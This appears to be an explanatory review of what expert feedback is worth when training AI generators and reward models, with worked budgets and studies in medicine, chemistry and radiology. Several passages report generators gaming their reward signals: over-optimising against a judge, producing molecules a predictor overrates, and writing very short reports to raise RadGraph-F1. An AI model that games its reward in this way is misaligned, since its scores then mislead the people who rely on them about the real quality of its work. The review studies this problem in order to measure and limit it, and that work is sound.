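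Rubrics can cost more than they seem to, because several people may work on each, as in RubricBench. If three people spend 20 minutes each, a rubric takes an hour of expert time, or $300 at a physician's rate. The same money would buy 30 two-minute verdicts at $10 each, so a rubric for a single prompt is cheaper than direct marking only if the judge uses it on more than 30 outputs. Reinforcement learning soon produces that many. Gunjal and colleagues' generator wrote 16 answers to each prompt, so a rubric would become cheaper the second time training reached the prompt, provided the judge applied it well.

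### Using a few expert labels to correct many machine labels

Suppose a team wants to know what share of a generator's answers physicians would accept. It has 10,000 answers and enough physician time to check 200. A judge model accepts 78% of all the answers. Physicians check a random 200 and accept 72%, while the judge accepts 80% of the same 200.

The judge is too lenient, but it still provides useful information. It accepted slightly more of the sample than of the whole set, so the sample was probably a little better than average, and the physicians' 72% is probably a little high. The team can correct for this:

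$$\hat{q}=\bar{E}_n+\lambda\,(\bar{J}_N-\bar{J}_n)$$

Here $\bar{E}_n$ is the experts' acceptance rate on the sample, $\bar{J}_n$ is the judge's rate on the same sample, and $\bar{J}_N$ is the judge's rate on the many other answers. With $\lambda=1$ the estimate is $72+(78-80)=70\%$. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. The best $\lambda$ depends on how strongly the judge's verdicts correlate with the experts'. If they are uncorrelated, the best $\lambda$ is zero and the estimate is simply the experts' rate.

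The gain in precision depends on the correlation $r$ between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. If machine verdicts are plentiful and the team uses the best $\lambda$, then $n$ expert labels do the work of

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1-r^2}$$

If the judge and the physicians agree on 88% of the 200 answers, the acceptance rates above imply a correlation of 0.69 between their verdicts. The 200 physician verdicts then give as precise an estimate as about 380 would without the judge, and the standard error falls from 3.2 percentage points to 2.3.

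| Correlation between judge and expert | What 100 expert labels are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.38 | 117 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.8 | 278 |
| 0.9 | 526 |
| 0.95 | 1,026 |

The first row is the correlation implied by physicians' agreement with each other on HealthBench. A judge that agrees with a physician as much as a second physician does would therefore save only about 15% of the labels on that task. Most of the savings require higher correlations, which judges seldom reach in difficult fields.

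With $r=0.7$, even a million machine verdicts only double the value of the expert labels, because the remaining uncertainty is about how wrong the judge is, and only experts can reduce that.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a related approach by building the judge's error rates into the estimate. In the simplest version, if a judge accepts 90% of sound answers and 20% of faulty ones, and it accepts 69% of all answers, then the share that is sound is $(69-20)/(90-20)=70\%$. This calculation requires the judge's error rates, though, and a team that measured them on last year's generator may get the wrong estimate for this year's.

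### When the judge is no better than the generator

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a limit on this saving in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. If the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the generator's answers, then $r^2$ is at most one half, so the judge can at best double the value of the expert labels. The limit holds for any method that corrects the judge with a random sample of expert labels and gives the right answer on average.

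An example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose a generator answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge is wrong about 10 of the answers. The most useful judge with that error rate rejects all ten wrong answers and ten right ones. Its correlation with the experts is 0.67, which makes each expert label worth 1.8 labels used without a judge. A judge that accepts five wrong answers and rejects five right ones also agrees with the experts 90% of the time, but its correlation is 0.44, and each label is worth only 1.25.

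High agreement between an automated judge and experts doesn't guarantee that the judge will reduce the number of expert labels needed. If experts accept 95% of outputs, a judge that accepts a random 95% will agree with them 90.5% of the time. Its average acceptance rate will also be correct, but its decisions will have zero correlation with the experts', and the team would need as many expert labels to confirm that average as it would without the judge.

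The uncorrected judge can also put models in the wrong order. Suppose every model correctly answers the questions the judge would get right, and the better models also correctly answer some the judge would get wrong. The judge marks those correct answers as wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score. Dorner and colleagues showed this reversal with GPT-4 as the judge, using partly simulated models. A judge with 95% agreement can be off by 5 percentage points in either direction, so its scores reliably rank two models only if their true accuracies differ by more than 10 points.

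In the experiments, the saving was often well below the limit. It exceeded a factor of two only when strong models judged much weaker ones. Using the judge's probabilities instead of a yes or no increased the saving, but not beyond the limit for the strongest model tested. The experiments used models that are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models a team uses.

A team can do better when judging is much easier than doing the task, or when it has enough data to train a specialised judge. For example, a model that couldn't write a good treatment plan may still recognise a dangerous one. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the generator, the limit rises from two to four, which is one reason to measure the judge's accuracy on the task itself.

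### Why a saving in measurement may not help training

Because the correction applies to an average, it can show that a judge accepts 8% too many answers but not which ones. Lowering every score by the same amount wouldn't change what the generator learns.

The formula also assumes that the labelled outputs are a random sample of the ones the team wants to measure. Training changes those outputs, so a correlation of 0.9 measured at the start may be much lower a few hundred steps later. The team can measure the correlation again with fresh labels and get an unbiased estimate of quality, but by then the generator may already have learned the wrong behaviour.

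Expert labels can also be worth more in training than the formula suggests, because a reward model may learn a rule, such as a dosing limit, from one label and apply it to thousands of new outputs. How much the model generalises has to be measured by experiment, since it can't be inferred from the correlation.

### Choosing which outputs people should label

A team can have people label some outputs and a model label the rest. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes HyPER, a system that chooses how to split the work. It first learns to predict how good a reward model will be from the kinds of examples that people labelled in its training data, such as those with long prompts or two similar answers. It then considers many ways to divide the labelling between people and GPT-4, and picks the one with the best predicted result.

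In the best mixture of human and model labels for a dataset of over 10,000 comparisons, people labelled about 37%, and the resulting reward model scored higher than one trained on human labels alone. Human labels helped most with prompts of moderate complexity or moderate safety concern. Miranda suggests that simple cases may not need a person and that complex ones may be as hard for people as for the model.

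That explanation fits the crowdworkers who did the labelling, but a specialist might be most useful on the complex cases that crowdworkers find too hard. The system also learned from examples that both people and GPT-4 had labelled, so before saving any money, a team would have to pay for a similar set or hope that the published pattern applies to its own field.

The test was also limited. HyPER's score came from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 doesn't consistently improve results on other tests.

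Liu and colleagues compared human and machine labelling more directly. They started with a reward model trained on a small, carefully checked set of preferences, then added pairs labelled by people or by language models. Human labels raised the reward model's average score by 2.3 points, while labels from unaided language models raised it by 0.1, which may be chance. When the language models first saw similar pairs that people had already labelled, the score was 0.9 points higher than with their unaided labels. Past human labels can therefore improve new machine labels at little extra cost, though in this test the improved labels still helped less than human ones.

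A second comparison may be more useful for planning, because it varied what the human annotators had to work with:

| What annotators received | Reward model's average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and instructions for judging it | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a strict procedure | 74.2 | +3.2 |

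The three groups of examples weren't identical, and reward models trained on them differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the first gain could be due to chance, but the last is too large for that. Annotators with tools had to check facts with a search engine and have a model run the code, and they remained responsible for the verdict. They presumably took longer over each pair, but Liu and colleagues don't compare the costs. For $10,000, a team could buy 1,000 quick labels or 250 that take four times as long, and these results suggest the quick ones may be worth very little.

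The tools do carry a risk of anchoring, so annotators should record a first verdict before they open any.

Their system also searched for examples like those the reward model got wrong. It fetched up to eight similar pairs for each checked pair the model got wrong, and one if the model was right with probability 0.9. The comparisons above varied how pairs were labelled but didn't test this search separately, so they don't show how much it helped.

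### Choosing whose judgement to collect

People with different needs may want different answers, and a model may predict some people's preferences much better than others'. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, published in October, propose a way to divide a labelling budget among them. A base model first guesses each person's choice between two answers. Other models then estimate how far off the guess is likely to be:

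$$s=\mu(1-p)^2+(1-\mu)p^2$$

Here $p$ is the base model's probability that the person prefers the first answer, and $\mu$ is the average probability from three other models. If $p$ and $\mu$ are both 0.9, then $s$ is 0.09. If $p$ is 0.9 but $\mu$ is 0.3, then $s$ is 0.57. If $p$ is 0.5, then $s$ is 0.25 whatever $\mu$ is. The method therefore prioritizes human review of cases where the base model is confident and probably wrong. A common alternative starts with the cases where the model is least certain, so it would put $p=0.5$ first.

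The system multiplies this score by two weights. One favours any group the developer chooses, and the other is larger for people whose preferences the labels represent poorly. In the main setting, someone with an accuracy score of 0.77 gets about 1.6 times the weight of someone with 0.87. After that person receives a few labels, their weight falls and others move up the list.

With true labels for 20% of the comparisons, training recovered 75–86% of the improvement that labelling all of them would have brought. Choosing the least certain cases to label recovered 40–49%, and the best alternative method recovered 50–59%. On the underlying score, though, the lead over the best alternative was at most about half a percentage point.

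The "people" were also user profiles with synthetic preferences. In a small follow-up, 13 human raters ranked answers by how well they suited the profiles. The new method and full labelling had nearly the same average rank (2.30 and 2.31, where 1 is best), but the raters ranked full labelling first more often.

A hospital could apply the same idea to specialists, giving more weight to paediatricians if its judge model mostly learned from doctors who treat adults. That would leave less of the labelling budget for other groups. When Ding and colleagues doubled the weight of a chosen tenth of the profiles without protecting the others, that tenth received over a third of the budget.

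In a simple simulation, choosing comparisons well can save even more. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, ranked 100 items with known quality by pairing those that seemed close, as a chess tournament does. A fifty-fifty pair is more informative than one in which an item has a 90% chance of winning, because the result is harder to predict. Their method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons to reach an accuracy that took over 17,500 random ones, a saving of about 86%.

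That saving applies to ranking a fixed set of items, but a reward model has to score outputs nobody has ranked. A real expert would also hesitate longest over close pairs. Experts have to remain available for several rounds, because each round's results determine the next pairs.

### When to collect fresh feedback

If a generator changes during training, a team may do better to spread its expert time over several rounds. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this by having Qwen3-8B, a small open model, write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 plan experiments in AI safety research. In both cases the "expert" was a stronger Claude model, which wrote a detailed critique of each output and scored it out of 100.

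Training each generator directly on about 100,000 of the expert's marks raised the average mark by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans. No human expert could supply that many marks, so the next step was to test how much of this gain a cheaper reward model could recover. The generator's own base model, acting as the judge without any help, recovered 8% of the gain for stories and 39% for plans.

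One version of the method changes only the reward model's instructions. For the stories it worked as follows:

1. The generator writes new stories, and the expert critiques and marks them.
2. A strong language model turns ten of the critiques into a rubric, and repeats this with different samples to produce 20 candidate rubrics.
3. The researchers compare each candidate's marks with the expert's on 800 stories and keep the best three.
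4. The generator trains for 50 steps on marks from the reward model using those rubrics.
5. The expert marks 100 new stories. If the average hasn't clearly fallen, training continues from step 4. If it has, the generator has started to over-optimise, and the process returns to step 1.

The researchers checked so often because they found over-optimisation hard to undo. They used most of the expert's marks for these checks and for choosing between rubrics, and few for writing the rubrics.

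The second version fine-tunes the reward model on the expert's critiques and marks for a new batch of outputs. It does this every few hundred steps, whether or not over-optimisation has occurred.

| Reward model | Stories: share of gain recovered | Stories: saving in expert samples | Plans: share of gain recovered | Plans: saving in expert samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric in the prompt | Up to 35% | About 50 times fewer | About 35% | About 30 times fewer |
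| Fine-tuned, smaller batches | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer | 100% | 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned, larger batches | 100% | 3 times fewer | 100% | – |

For the plans, the rubrics did no better than the original instructions, which had already recovered 39%. In both tasks, prompted reward models improved little after the first update. A rubric may add little information that a more capable reward model doesn't already have.

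Fine-tuning worked much better but still needed many samples. The smallest version started with 3,000 critiques of stories and added 1,500 in each later round. With too few critiques, fine-tuning made the reward model agree less with the expert. A team that can afford only a few hundred critiques is probably better off putting them into instructions.

The later rounds did matter for the fine-tuned version. The researchers used story reward models from different rounds to train new generators from the beginning. The reward models from the second and third rounds recovered the full gain, but the one from the first round, which had been trained only on the original generator's stories, did not. A team that spent its whole budget before training started would have only that first reward model.

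### Written critiques or scores

Ye and Benton also trained a reward model on the expert's marks without the critiques, using as much data as for the largest fine-tuned version. The generator began to over-optimise against it within 200 steps of every update. A critique might identify a flaw that the reward model can look for in other stories, such as an ending that contradicts the first page, whereas a mark of 62 is only an overall score for one story.

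Critiques worked even without marks. The researchers showed the reward model an expert's critique and had it write its own assessment. They discarded assessments that mentioned the critique and trained the reward model on the rest. This recovered about 80% of the gain, as much as critiques with marks did, so a busy specialist could dictate what is wrong with an output without giving it a mark.

A person takes longer to write a critique than to give a mark, a difference that doesn't show when a language model acts as the expert. But the version trained only on critiques used less than a sixth as many outputs as the version trained only on marks, and the marks still produced a fragile reward model. Critiques may therefore be worth collecting even if each takes several times as long as a mark.

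Ye and Benton tried selecting the outputs on which the reward model's marks varied most, and those on which it disagreed most with the expert, but neither method produced better instructions than random selection. Results differed more between two rubrics written from the same samples than between the selection methods' averages. This doesn't contradict the gains from choosing comparisons in other work, because Ye and Benton tested selection only for reward models that take five or ten examples in a prompt. A fine-tuned reward model that learns from thousands might benefit. Random selection is a sensible default, especially since the same labels can then be used to measure quality.

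The main weakness of this evidence is that the expert was a Claude model, not a human specialist. A single model applies a fairly consistent standard, with repeated marks for the same story varying by 4 or 5 points, while human specialists may disagree about what makes a story good. It can also mark thousands of outputs overnight. The researchers also ran each method only once or twice. The savings show what may be possible, but a human team shouldn't plan on matching them.

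Human experts are also harder to schedule. Lambert notes that suppliers book sought-after specialists weeks ahead, so a team can't easily call them in on the day over-optimisation starts. Updates at fixed intervals fit these bookings better. A team may also need the same people again much later. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of models on executive decisions, warns that extending the results to newer models becomes harder as the organisation loses access to its original experts.

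### A worked budget of $30,000

Suppose a team is training a model to answer medical questions and has $30,000 to pay physicians, which buys 100 hours at $300 an hour. Suppose also that a yes-or-no verdict takes two minutes ($10) and a written critique takes six ($30).

Even the smallest fine-tuned version in Ye and Benton's experiment would be too expensive. Its first 3,000 critiques would cost $90,000, and each later round another $45,000. The prompted version used about 3,000 expert samples for the stories, which would take the whole budget even as plain verdicts. The team therefore has to use the prompted version with smaller samples. One possible division is:

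| Use of physicians' time | Amount | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write general criteria | Two physicians draft, a third merges | 10 | $3,000 |
| Critique answers before training | 200 critiques | 20 | $6,000 |
| Check the judge before training | 300 answers, two verdicts each | 20 | $6,000 |
| Check for over-optimisation | 7 checks of 100 verdicts | 23 | $7,000 |
| Critique later answers | 100 critiques | 10 | $3,000 |
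| Keep for the final test | 500 verdicts | 17 | $5,000 |

The 200 critiques are enough for 20 sets of instructions, each written from ten critiques, and the 300 answers help to choose among them. Luck will account for part of the best set's score on those answers, so its agreement with physicians on new answers is likely to be a little lower. There is only one later round of critiques because prompted reward models gained so little from further rounds.

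Each check during training gives only a rough estimate. If physicians accept about 70% of answers, 100 verdicts have a standard error of 4.6 points, so a fall between two checks would have to be about 13 points to be distinguishable from chance. Adding many verdicts from an automated judge that has a correlation of 0.7 with the physicians would reduce that to about 9 points. Such a check would detect a fall as steep as the early one of about 20 points in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, but it could easily miss a slow decline. The judge that supplies the extra verdicts should not be the one used in training.

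The team also needs a budget for the judge. At the 2023 price of 4 cents per verdict, 50,000 training verdicts would cost $2,000. Averaging six verdicts for each answer, as Ye and Benton did for the stories, would raise that to $12,000. A judge that costs 20 times as much per verdict would cost $40,000 with only one verdict per answer. That is more than the cost of all the physicians' time, so the team would probably have to keep that judge for occasional samples.

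The division would look very different for cell images. At ten seconds each, $30,000 would buy 36,000 verdicts, about nine times as many as the pathologist gave in Sun and colleagues' study. A tenth of that study's verdicts were enough to improve the generator, and would cost about $330. A team could afford to train a reward model on direct verdicts, repeat the labelling as the generator changed, and still have most of its money left.

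## Testing whether expert feedback improved the outputs

Suppose the team with the $30,000 budget finishes training, and physicians accept more of the model's answers than before. The improvement may have come from the physicians' judgements, or from training for longer and on more examples. A cheaper source of feedback might also have worked just as well. To find out, the team has to compare versions of the model that differ only in where their feedback came from.

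### Five copies of one generator

The team makes five copies of the generator, leaves one unchanged, and trains the other four with the same method and settings but on different labels.

| Copy | Feedback | What the expert copy's lead over it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | None | The whole effect of training on expert feedback |
| Shuffled labels | The experts' verdicts, reassigned to outputs at random | The effect of the verdicts, without the effect of extra training |
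| Automated signal | Scores from a classifier, test suite or judge model | What experts add over a machine |
| Non-expert raters | Verdicts from people without specialist training | What specialist knowledge adds |
| Experts | Specialists' verdicts | – |

Shuffling the labels keeps the number of outputs and the share accepted the same, but the labels no longer give any information about individual outputs. If the copy trained on shuffled labels improves anyway, the cause is the extra training. When outputs fall into categories, such as types of blood cell, it's better to shuffle within each category. Otherwise the shuffling also hides which categories the generator does badly, which anyone could learn from a simple count. Training this copy takes no extra expert time, and it would have settled one of the doubts about the pathologist's feedback on blood cells.

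The team should spend the same amount on each kind of feedback. If a physician's verdict costs $10 and a non-expert's costs $1, then $5,000 buys 500 physician verdicts or 5,000 non-expert ones. Comparing 500 of each would show whether a physician's verdict is better, but not whether it's worth ten times the price. Expert time spent building or checking the automated signal counts towards that signal's budget.

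For the final comparison, new experts judge outputs from all five copies in random order, without knowing which copy produced each one. If the experts who supplied the training labels did the judging, the expert copy would benefit from having learned their personal habits. For the same reason, no copy should have trained on the final measure, which could be a set of held-out expert criteria, a practical test on real data or a laboratory measurement.

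### How many outputs, raters and training runs

Suppose experts would accept 60% of the outputs from one copy and 70% from another. The usual formula for the number of outputs needed from each is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{7.85\times(0.24+0.21)}{0.01}\approx 350$$

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it will detect a real difference of this size four times out of five.

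That is enough to measure the whole effect of feedback, but the effect of expertise may be much smaller. For example, experts might accept 60% of outputs without feedback, 63% with shuffled labels, 67% with non-expert labels and 70% with expert labels. Extra training would account for three of the ten points, non-experts' judgement for four, and expertise for only the last three. Telling 67% from 70% takes about 3,800 outputs from each copy. At $10 a verdict, judging both copies' outputs would cost about $75,000, more than twice the team's budget. A team of this size therefore can't rule out a small benefit from expertise, although it can detect a large one.

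The formula also holds only if every verdict is independent. If seven raters judge 50 outputs each from one copy, and seven other raters do the same for the other copy, a few strict raters can make one copy look worse. If differences between raters account for only 5% of the variation in verdicts, the number needed rises by a factor of $1+49\times0.05=3.45$, to about 1,200 outputs per copy. Having every rater judge outputs from every copy removes most of this problem, but some remains because raters also differ in which faults they mind most.

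In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists tried to spot synthetic X-rays. They caught 45% of them and wrongly suspected 7.6% of the real ones. On synthetic images that a model had based on a real X-ray, their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.13), so four other radiologists might have caught noticeably more or fewer. Because the 5,120 verdicts on synthetic images came from only four people and 320 source cases, the researchers used a statistical model that allows for differences between readers and between cases.

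Results also vary between training runs with identical settings. Suppose the standard deviation between runs is three percentage points. With one run per copy and 350 outputs from each, the power to detect the ten-point difference falls from 80% to about 44%. If each copy's 350 outputs come from three separate runs, the power is about 63%. Many studies train each copy only once, and collecting more ratings can't make up for that.

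### Chemists who correct a misled predictor

Drug designers often train a generator to propose molecules that will bind to a particular protein. Making and testing each molecule would take too long, so the generator trains against a predictor that has learned from molecules with known results. Because these known molecules are often few and similar, the generator finds unfamiliar ones that the predictor overrates. Generators exploit reward models and judge models in the same way. A chemist can look at the overrated molecules and correct the predictor.

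Sundin, Voronov and colleagues (2022) ran an early test in *Human-in-the-loop assisted de novo molecular design*. Their generator, REINVENT, writes molecules as strings of text and is trained by reinforcement learning. The target was DRD2, a dopamine receptor in the brain. They scored the results with an "oracle", another predictor trained on a large public dataset, and treated its predictions as the truth.

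In most of the experiments, the oracle also stood in for the chemist, sometimes with random noise added to its answers. The generated molecules reached an average oracle score of 0.6 (out of 1) after fewer than 70 questions when the answers were accurate, and after up to 190 when they were very noisy. These runs show that the method can learn from someone who knows the right answer, but not whether a chemist knows it, because the same oracle gave the feedback and scored the molecules.

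A real medicinal chemist, also a co-author, then rated 100 molecules in each of three runs. The average oracle score rose from 0.18 to 0.52, with standard errors of 0.06 and 0.15. In the best run it rose from 0.33 to 0.85. In another it didn't improve, which Sundin and colleagues attribute to poor starting data. The predictor had seen only ten molecules before the chemist started, so almost any correct information would have helped. The study had no comparison run that used a non-expert's ratings or shuffled the chemist's ratings.

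*Human-in-the-loop active learning for goal-oriented molecule generation* (Nahal, Menke and colleagues, 2024) followed this up with three chemists, again all co-authors. The predictor had learned from 240 molecules built around only two basic structures. Each chemist saw 150 generated molecules over three rounds and used a slider to show how far they agreed that each would bind to DRD2. The answers went into the predictor's training data, with more confident answers given more weight. The table gives averages for the 500 best-scoring molecules at the end.

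| Measure | No feedback | Chemist 1 | Chemist 2 | Chemist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity according to the predictor | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Activity according to the oracle | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Difficulty of making the molecule (lower is easier) | 3.04 | 2.75 | 2.82 | 3.08 |
| Predicted safety for the heart (higher is safer) | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Without feedback, the generator clearly exploited the predictor, which rated the molecules at 0.93 when the oracle rated them at 0.50. Feedback from each of the three chemists narrowed this gap, which Nahal and colleagues count as an improvement. But the gap can narrow either because the molecules get better or because the predictor gives lower scores. Lower predictions accounted for about 70% of the change with the first chemist and all of it with the second. Only the third chemist's feedback led to clearly better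 molecules according to the oracle's scores.

With one run per chemist, the experiment can't separate the effects of experience, wording and luck. The third chemist had more experience in medicinal chemistry, which could explain the result, but the researchers had also changed the question. They asked the first two chemists how much they would "prioritize" each molecule as a DRD2 binder. The first chemist took this to mean how promising the molecule was as a starting point for a drug, and favoured molecules that were stable and easy to make. The second also misunderstood the purpose. The researchers then asked the third chemist directly about agreement with the prediction.

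The first two chemists' feedback still produced molecules that were significantly easier to make, so the generator seems to have learned what they were actually judging. The simulations don't include chemists who answer a different question from the one they were asked. The simulated chemist gives the right answer plus noise that averages out to zero, and both studies found that their methods coped well with such noise. A chemist who answers a different question is wrong in the same direction every time, so the errors don't average out.

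Nahal and colleagues also compared simulated feedback with cheaper remedies. When the goal was a particular level of fat solubility, keeping the generator close to the known molecules reduced the prediction error more than feedback did, but limited the chemistry the generator could explore. For DRD2, simulated feedback beat this remedy and two others. They didn't run these comparisons with the real chemists, and nobody made and tested the molecules in either study.

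### Learning chemists' taste

Chemists also have preferences about molecules in general, whatever the target. Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, asked 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis which of two molecules they would rather pursue. A reward model trained on more than 5,000 answers predicted new choices moderately well, scoring 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its score was still rising with additional answers when data collection ended.

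Disagreement among the chemists limited what a model could learn from their feedback. In two preliminary rounds, the kappa between chemists was 0.40 and 0.32. When chemists judged the same pair again, the kappa with their own earlier answers was about 0.6. Some of the disagreement was therefore noise, but the lower agreement between chemists suggests that they also had different preferences.

The learned score correlated only weakly with standard measures of whether a molecule resembles a drug, so the chemists' answers added information. It is much less certain that the score leads to better generated molecules. Choung and colleagues used it to steer a generator and judged examples of the results reasonable, but they did not compare the results with those from a standard drug-likeness score or collect blinded ratings. They also had to stop or restrict the optimisation once scores approached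 the limits of the range seen in training, because otherwise the generator produced odd or invalid molecules that scored well.

More recent work often replaces the chemist with a language model. *LLM-to-Flow Distillation* (2026), for example, instructs a model to judge molecules as a medicinal chemist would, then trains a generator on its verdicts with ten rounds of direct preference optimisation. In a test of whether expertise helps, these verdicts count as automated feedback. A team could check such a judge against chemists before using it, and *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* has turned 1,000 of the Novartis pairs into a test for language models.

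### Seven months in a cancer laboratory

*FRAGMENTA* (Suzuki and LaBarbera, 2025) describes a generator that two medicinal chemists used for seven months in an academic cancer laboratory, starting from 104 molecules known to be active. The chemists gave feedback in ordinary language. In one set-up, AI engineers translated this feedback into changes to the generator's scoring function, and in another, language models did. In a third, a language model also replaced the chemists, using what the system had recorded from them earlier.

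The researchers counted molecules with a good docking score, a computed estimate of how well a molecule fits the target protein. They found 7 when engineers translated the feedback, 13 when language models did, and 11 when a language model also replaced the chemists. Suzuki and LaBarbera describe the rise from 7 to 13 as an 86% improvement, but with counts this small the difference is about 1.3 standard errors. Those two set-ups used the same chemists, so comparing them tests the effect of changing the translator but doesn't show whether the feedback was worth having. The table gives no docking result for the generator without feedback. However, one chemist who reviewed the results blind ranked the language-model set-up first.

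The same study has a second experiment with much better controls, but a language model supplied the "expert" feedback instead of a human chemist. The researchers ran each version five times on three proteins. The table shows the share of molecules with a good docking score after the last round.

| Feedback | Kinase | GPCR | Nuclear receptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 26.4% | 18.0% |
| Automated yes or no | 30.0% | 25.2% | 21.2% |
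| Automated score | 28.8% | 27.4% | 19.6% |
| Language model as chemist | 32.2% | 28.4% | 18.4% |

The largest gain from the simulated chemist, 4.4 points on the kinase, is smaller than the margin of error on either figure (6 to 8 points). On the nuclear receptor, yes-or-no feedback did better than the simulated chemist, which applied general rules for oral drugs. These included a ban on charged molecules, although about 40% of the known active molecules carried a charge. In one run, the share of good molecules rose to 27% by the third round, then fell to 14% by the sixth as the rules became stricter. A chemist who knew the target would probably have noticed the mistake, but the experiment couldn't test that.

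The simulated chemist also saw the molecules ranked by docking score, which was the measure used to judge the result, so even this experiment didn't keep its outcome measure separate from training.

Some newer tools would be harder to test in this way. *GEMS* (2026) gives chemists direct control over the search for molecules instead of using their feedback to adjust a scoring function, so there are no labels to shuffle. A fair comparison would have to give non-experts the same controls at the same cost.

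### Radiology reports without new radiologist feedback

Developers of models that write chest X-ray reports have mostly avoided asking radiologists which reports they prefer. Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CheXalign*, call the cost prohibitive. They had a model write four reports for each of 80,000 training examples. If a radiologist spent one minute on each report, reviewing them all would take over 5,300 hours and cost about $1.6 million at $300 an hour.

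The researchers used reports that radiologists had already written for these X-rays. They automatically scored four generated reports against the radiologist's report for each X-ray, then paired the best and worst for preference training. This improved the generated reports on CheXbert, a separate measure that checks whether two reports mention the same findings from a list of 14. Although the paper's title includes "without human feedback", every comparison relied on a radiologist's report, which hospitals had already paid for.

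One of the scores, GREEN, tended to be higher for longer reports. When a generated report was longer than the radiologist's, Hein and colleagues therefore divided its GREEN score by the ratio of its length to the radiologist's. For example, a report that scores 0.6 and is one and a half times as long as the radiologist's gets 0.4.

*Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared four automated rewards on the same model. Training with three of them improved every measure of report quality. Training with the fourth, RadGraph-F1, which compares the clinical findings in two reports, improved only the RadGraph-F1 score and led to very short reports. Relying on one score is therefore risky. In *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), RadGraph-F1 rose from 16.9 to 27.9 after reinforcement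 learning. A measure of wording similarity also rose slightly, from 22.0 to 23.4, which is reassuring, but neither score measures whether a radiologist would find fewer mistakes.

The word "preference" can also mislead readers of these studies, because two of them use it without having radiologists compare generated reports. *Radiology Report Generation via Multi-objective Preference Optimization* (2024) aims to match radiologists' preferences, which it represents as reward functions with different weights on fluency and accuracy. *Online Iterative Self-Alignment for Radiology Report Generation* (2025) derives its preference labels by scoring each generated report against the original.

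So none of these experiments shows whether radiologists' own preferences would work better. A fair test would cost less than $1.6 million. For $10,000, a team could buy about 2,000 comparisons at a minute each, train one copy of the model on them and another on as many automated pairs as it liked, and have other radiologists judge the results. The automated copy would probably train on many more pairs, but the radiologists' copy might still make fewer of the errors that the automated scores don't measure.

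### When clinicians' corrections teach the wrong thing

Clinicians who use AI drafts correct them as part of their work, so their edits could provide expert feedback at no extra cost. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) tested whether training on such edits improved a model's summaries of hospital stays. Training directly on the corrected summaries made the model's own summaries less faithful to the patient's notes. Training only on the edits the model could act on brought its summaries closer to what clinicians write and kept them largely faithful to the notes.

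The likely reason is that clinicians know things that aren't in the notes the model receives. If a doctor adds a detail from memory, the correction is right, but a model that learns to add similar details has to make them up. Radiologists' reports may cause the same problem, because they often compare an X-ray with an earlier one that the model hasn't seen. Accurate corrections like these can do harm, and training a copy of the model on shuffled labels wouldn't show why, so the team would have to check the outputs against the information the model was given.

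The gains from expert-based training can also depend on the measure. *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (2025) used preference training on nursing notes for patients with heart failure. The notes became more similar to a set produced by GPT and experts together. Perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is, fell by more than 15%, but the average prediction loss fell from 2.145 to 2.098, which could be chance. Perplexity is normally calculated from this loss, and a fall of that size would lower it by about 5%. The two figures must therefore come from different calculations, and neither measures whether the notes are correct.

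A more practical measure is how much a clinician would need to edit a draft. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) developed a judge model to help estimate this for replies to patients' messages. After fine-tuning on 450 examples, the judge matched 96% of the test annotations, which the researchers made themselves with guidance from clinicians. A hospital that already uses AI drafts could instead count the edits its clinicians make, although clinicians in a hurry may leave mistakes uncorrected.

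Professional writers' edits could train a reward model for fiction in the same way. Ye and Benton's story-writing experiment doesn't test this, because its expert was a Claude model.

### An optometrist's selection of retinal images

An older study of eye disease shows how much a result can depend on who does the counting. In *Synthetic artificial intelligence using generative adversarial network for retinal imaging* (2023), Wang, Lim and colleagues wanted to generate images of advanced macular degeneration, which damages the centre of the retina. Only 67 of their roughly 96,000 training images showed the advanced disease. An optometrist reviewed 5,000 generated images and picked out 117 that showed it and looked reasonably real. The researchers added these to the training data, retrained the generator, and repeated the process with another 183 images from the new version.

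A classifier then counted the advanced cases among 1,000 images from each version of the generator. It found none in the first, 491 in the second and 543 in the third. A few hundred expert choices appear to have produced a large improvement.

The optometrist's selections suggest a smaller improvement. The optometrist selected 117 images from the first version, or 2.3% of those examined, and 183 from the second, or 3.7% if the optometrist looked through 5,000 images again. That rise is too large to be chance, but it is much smaller than the rise from 0% to 49%. The optometrist also rejected images with too many broken blood vessels, so the second version may have drawn the disease much more often without drawing the rest of the eye much better.

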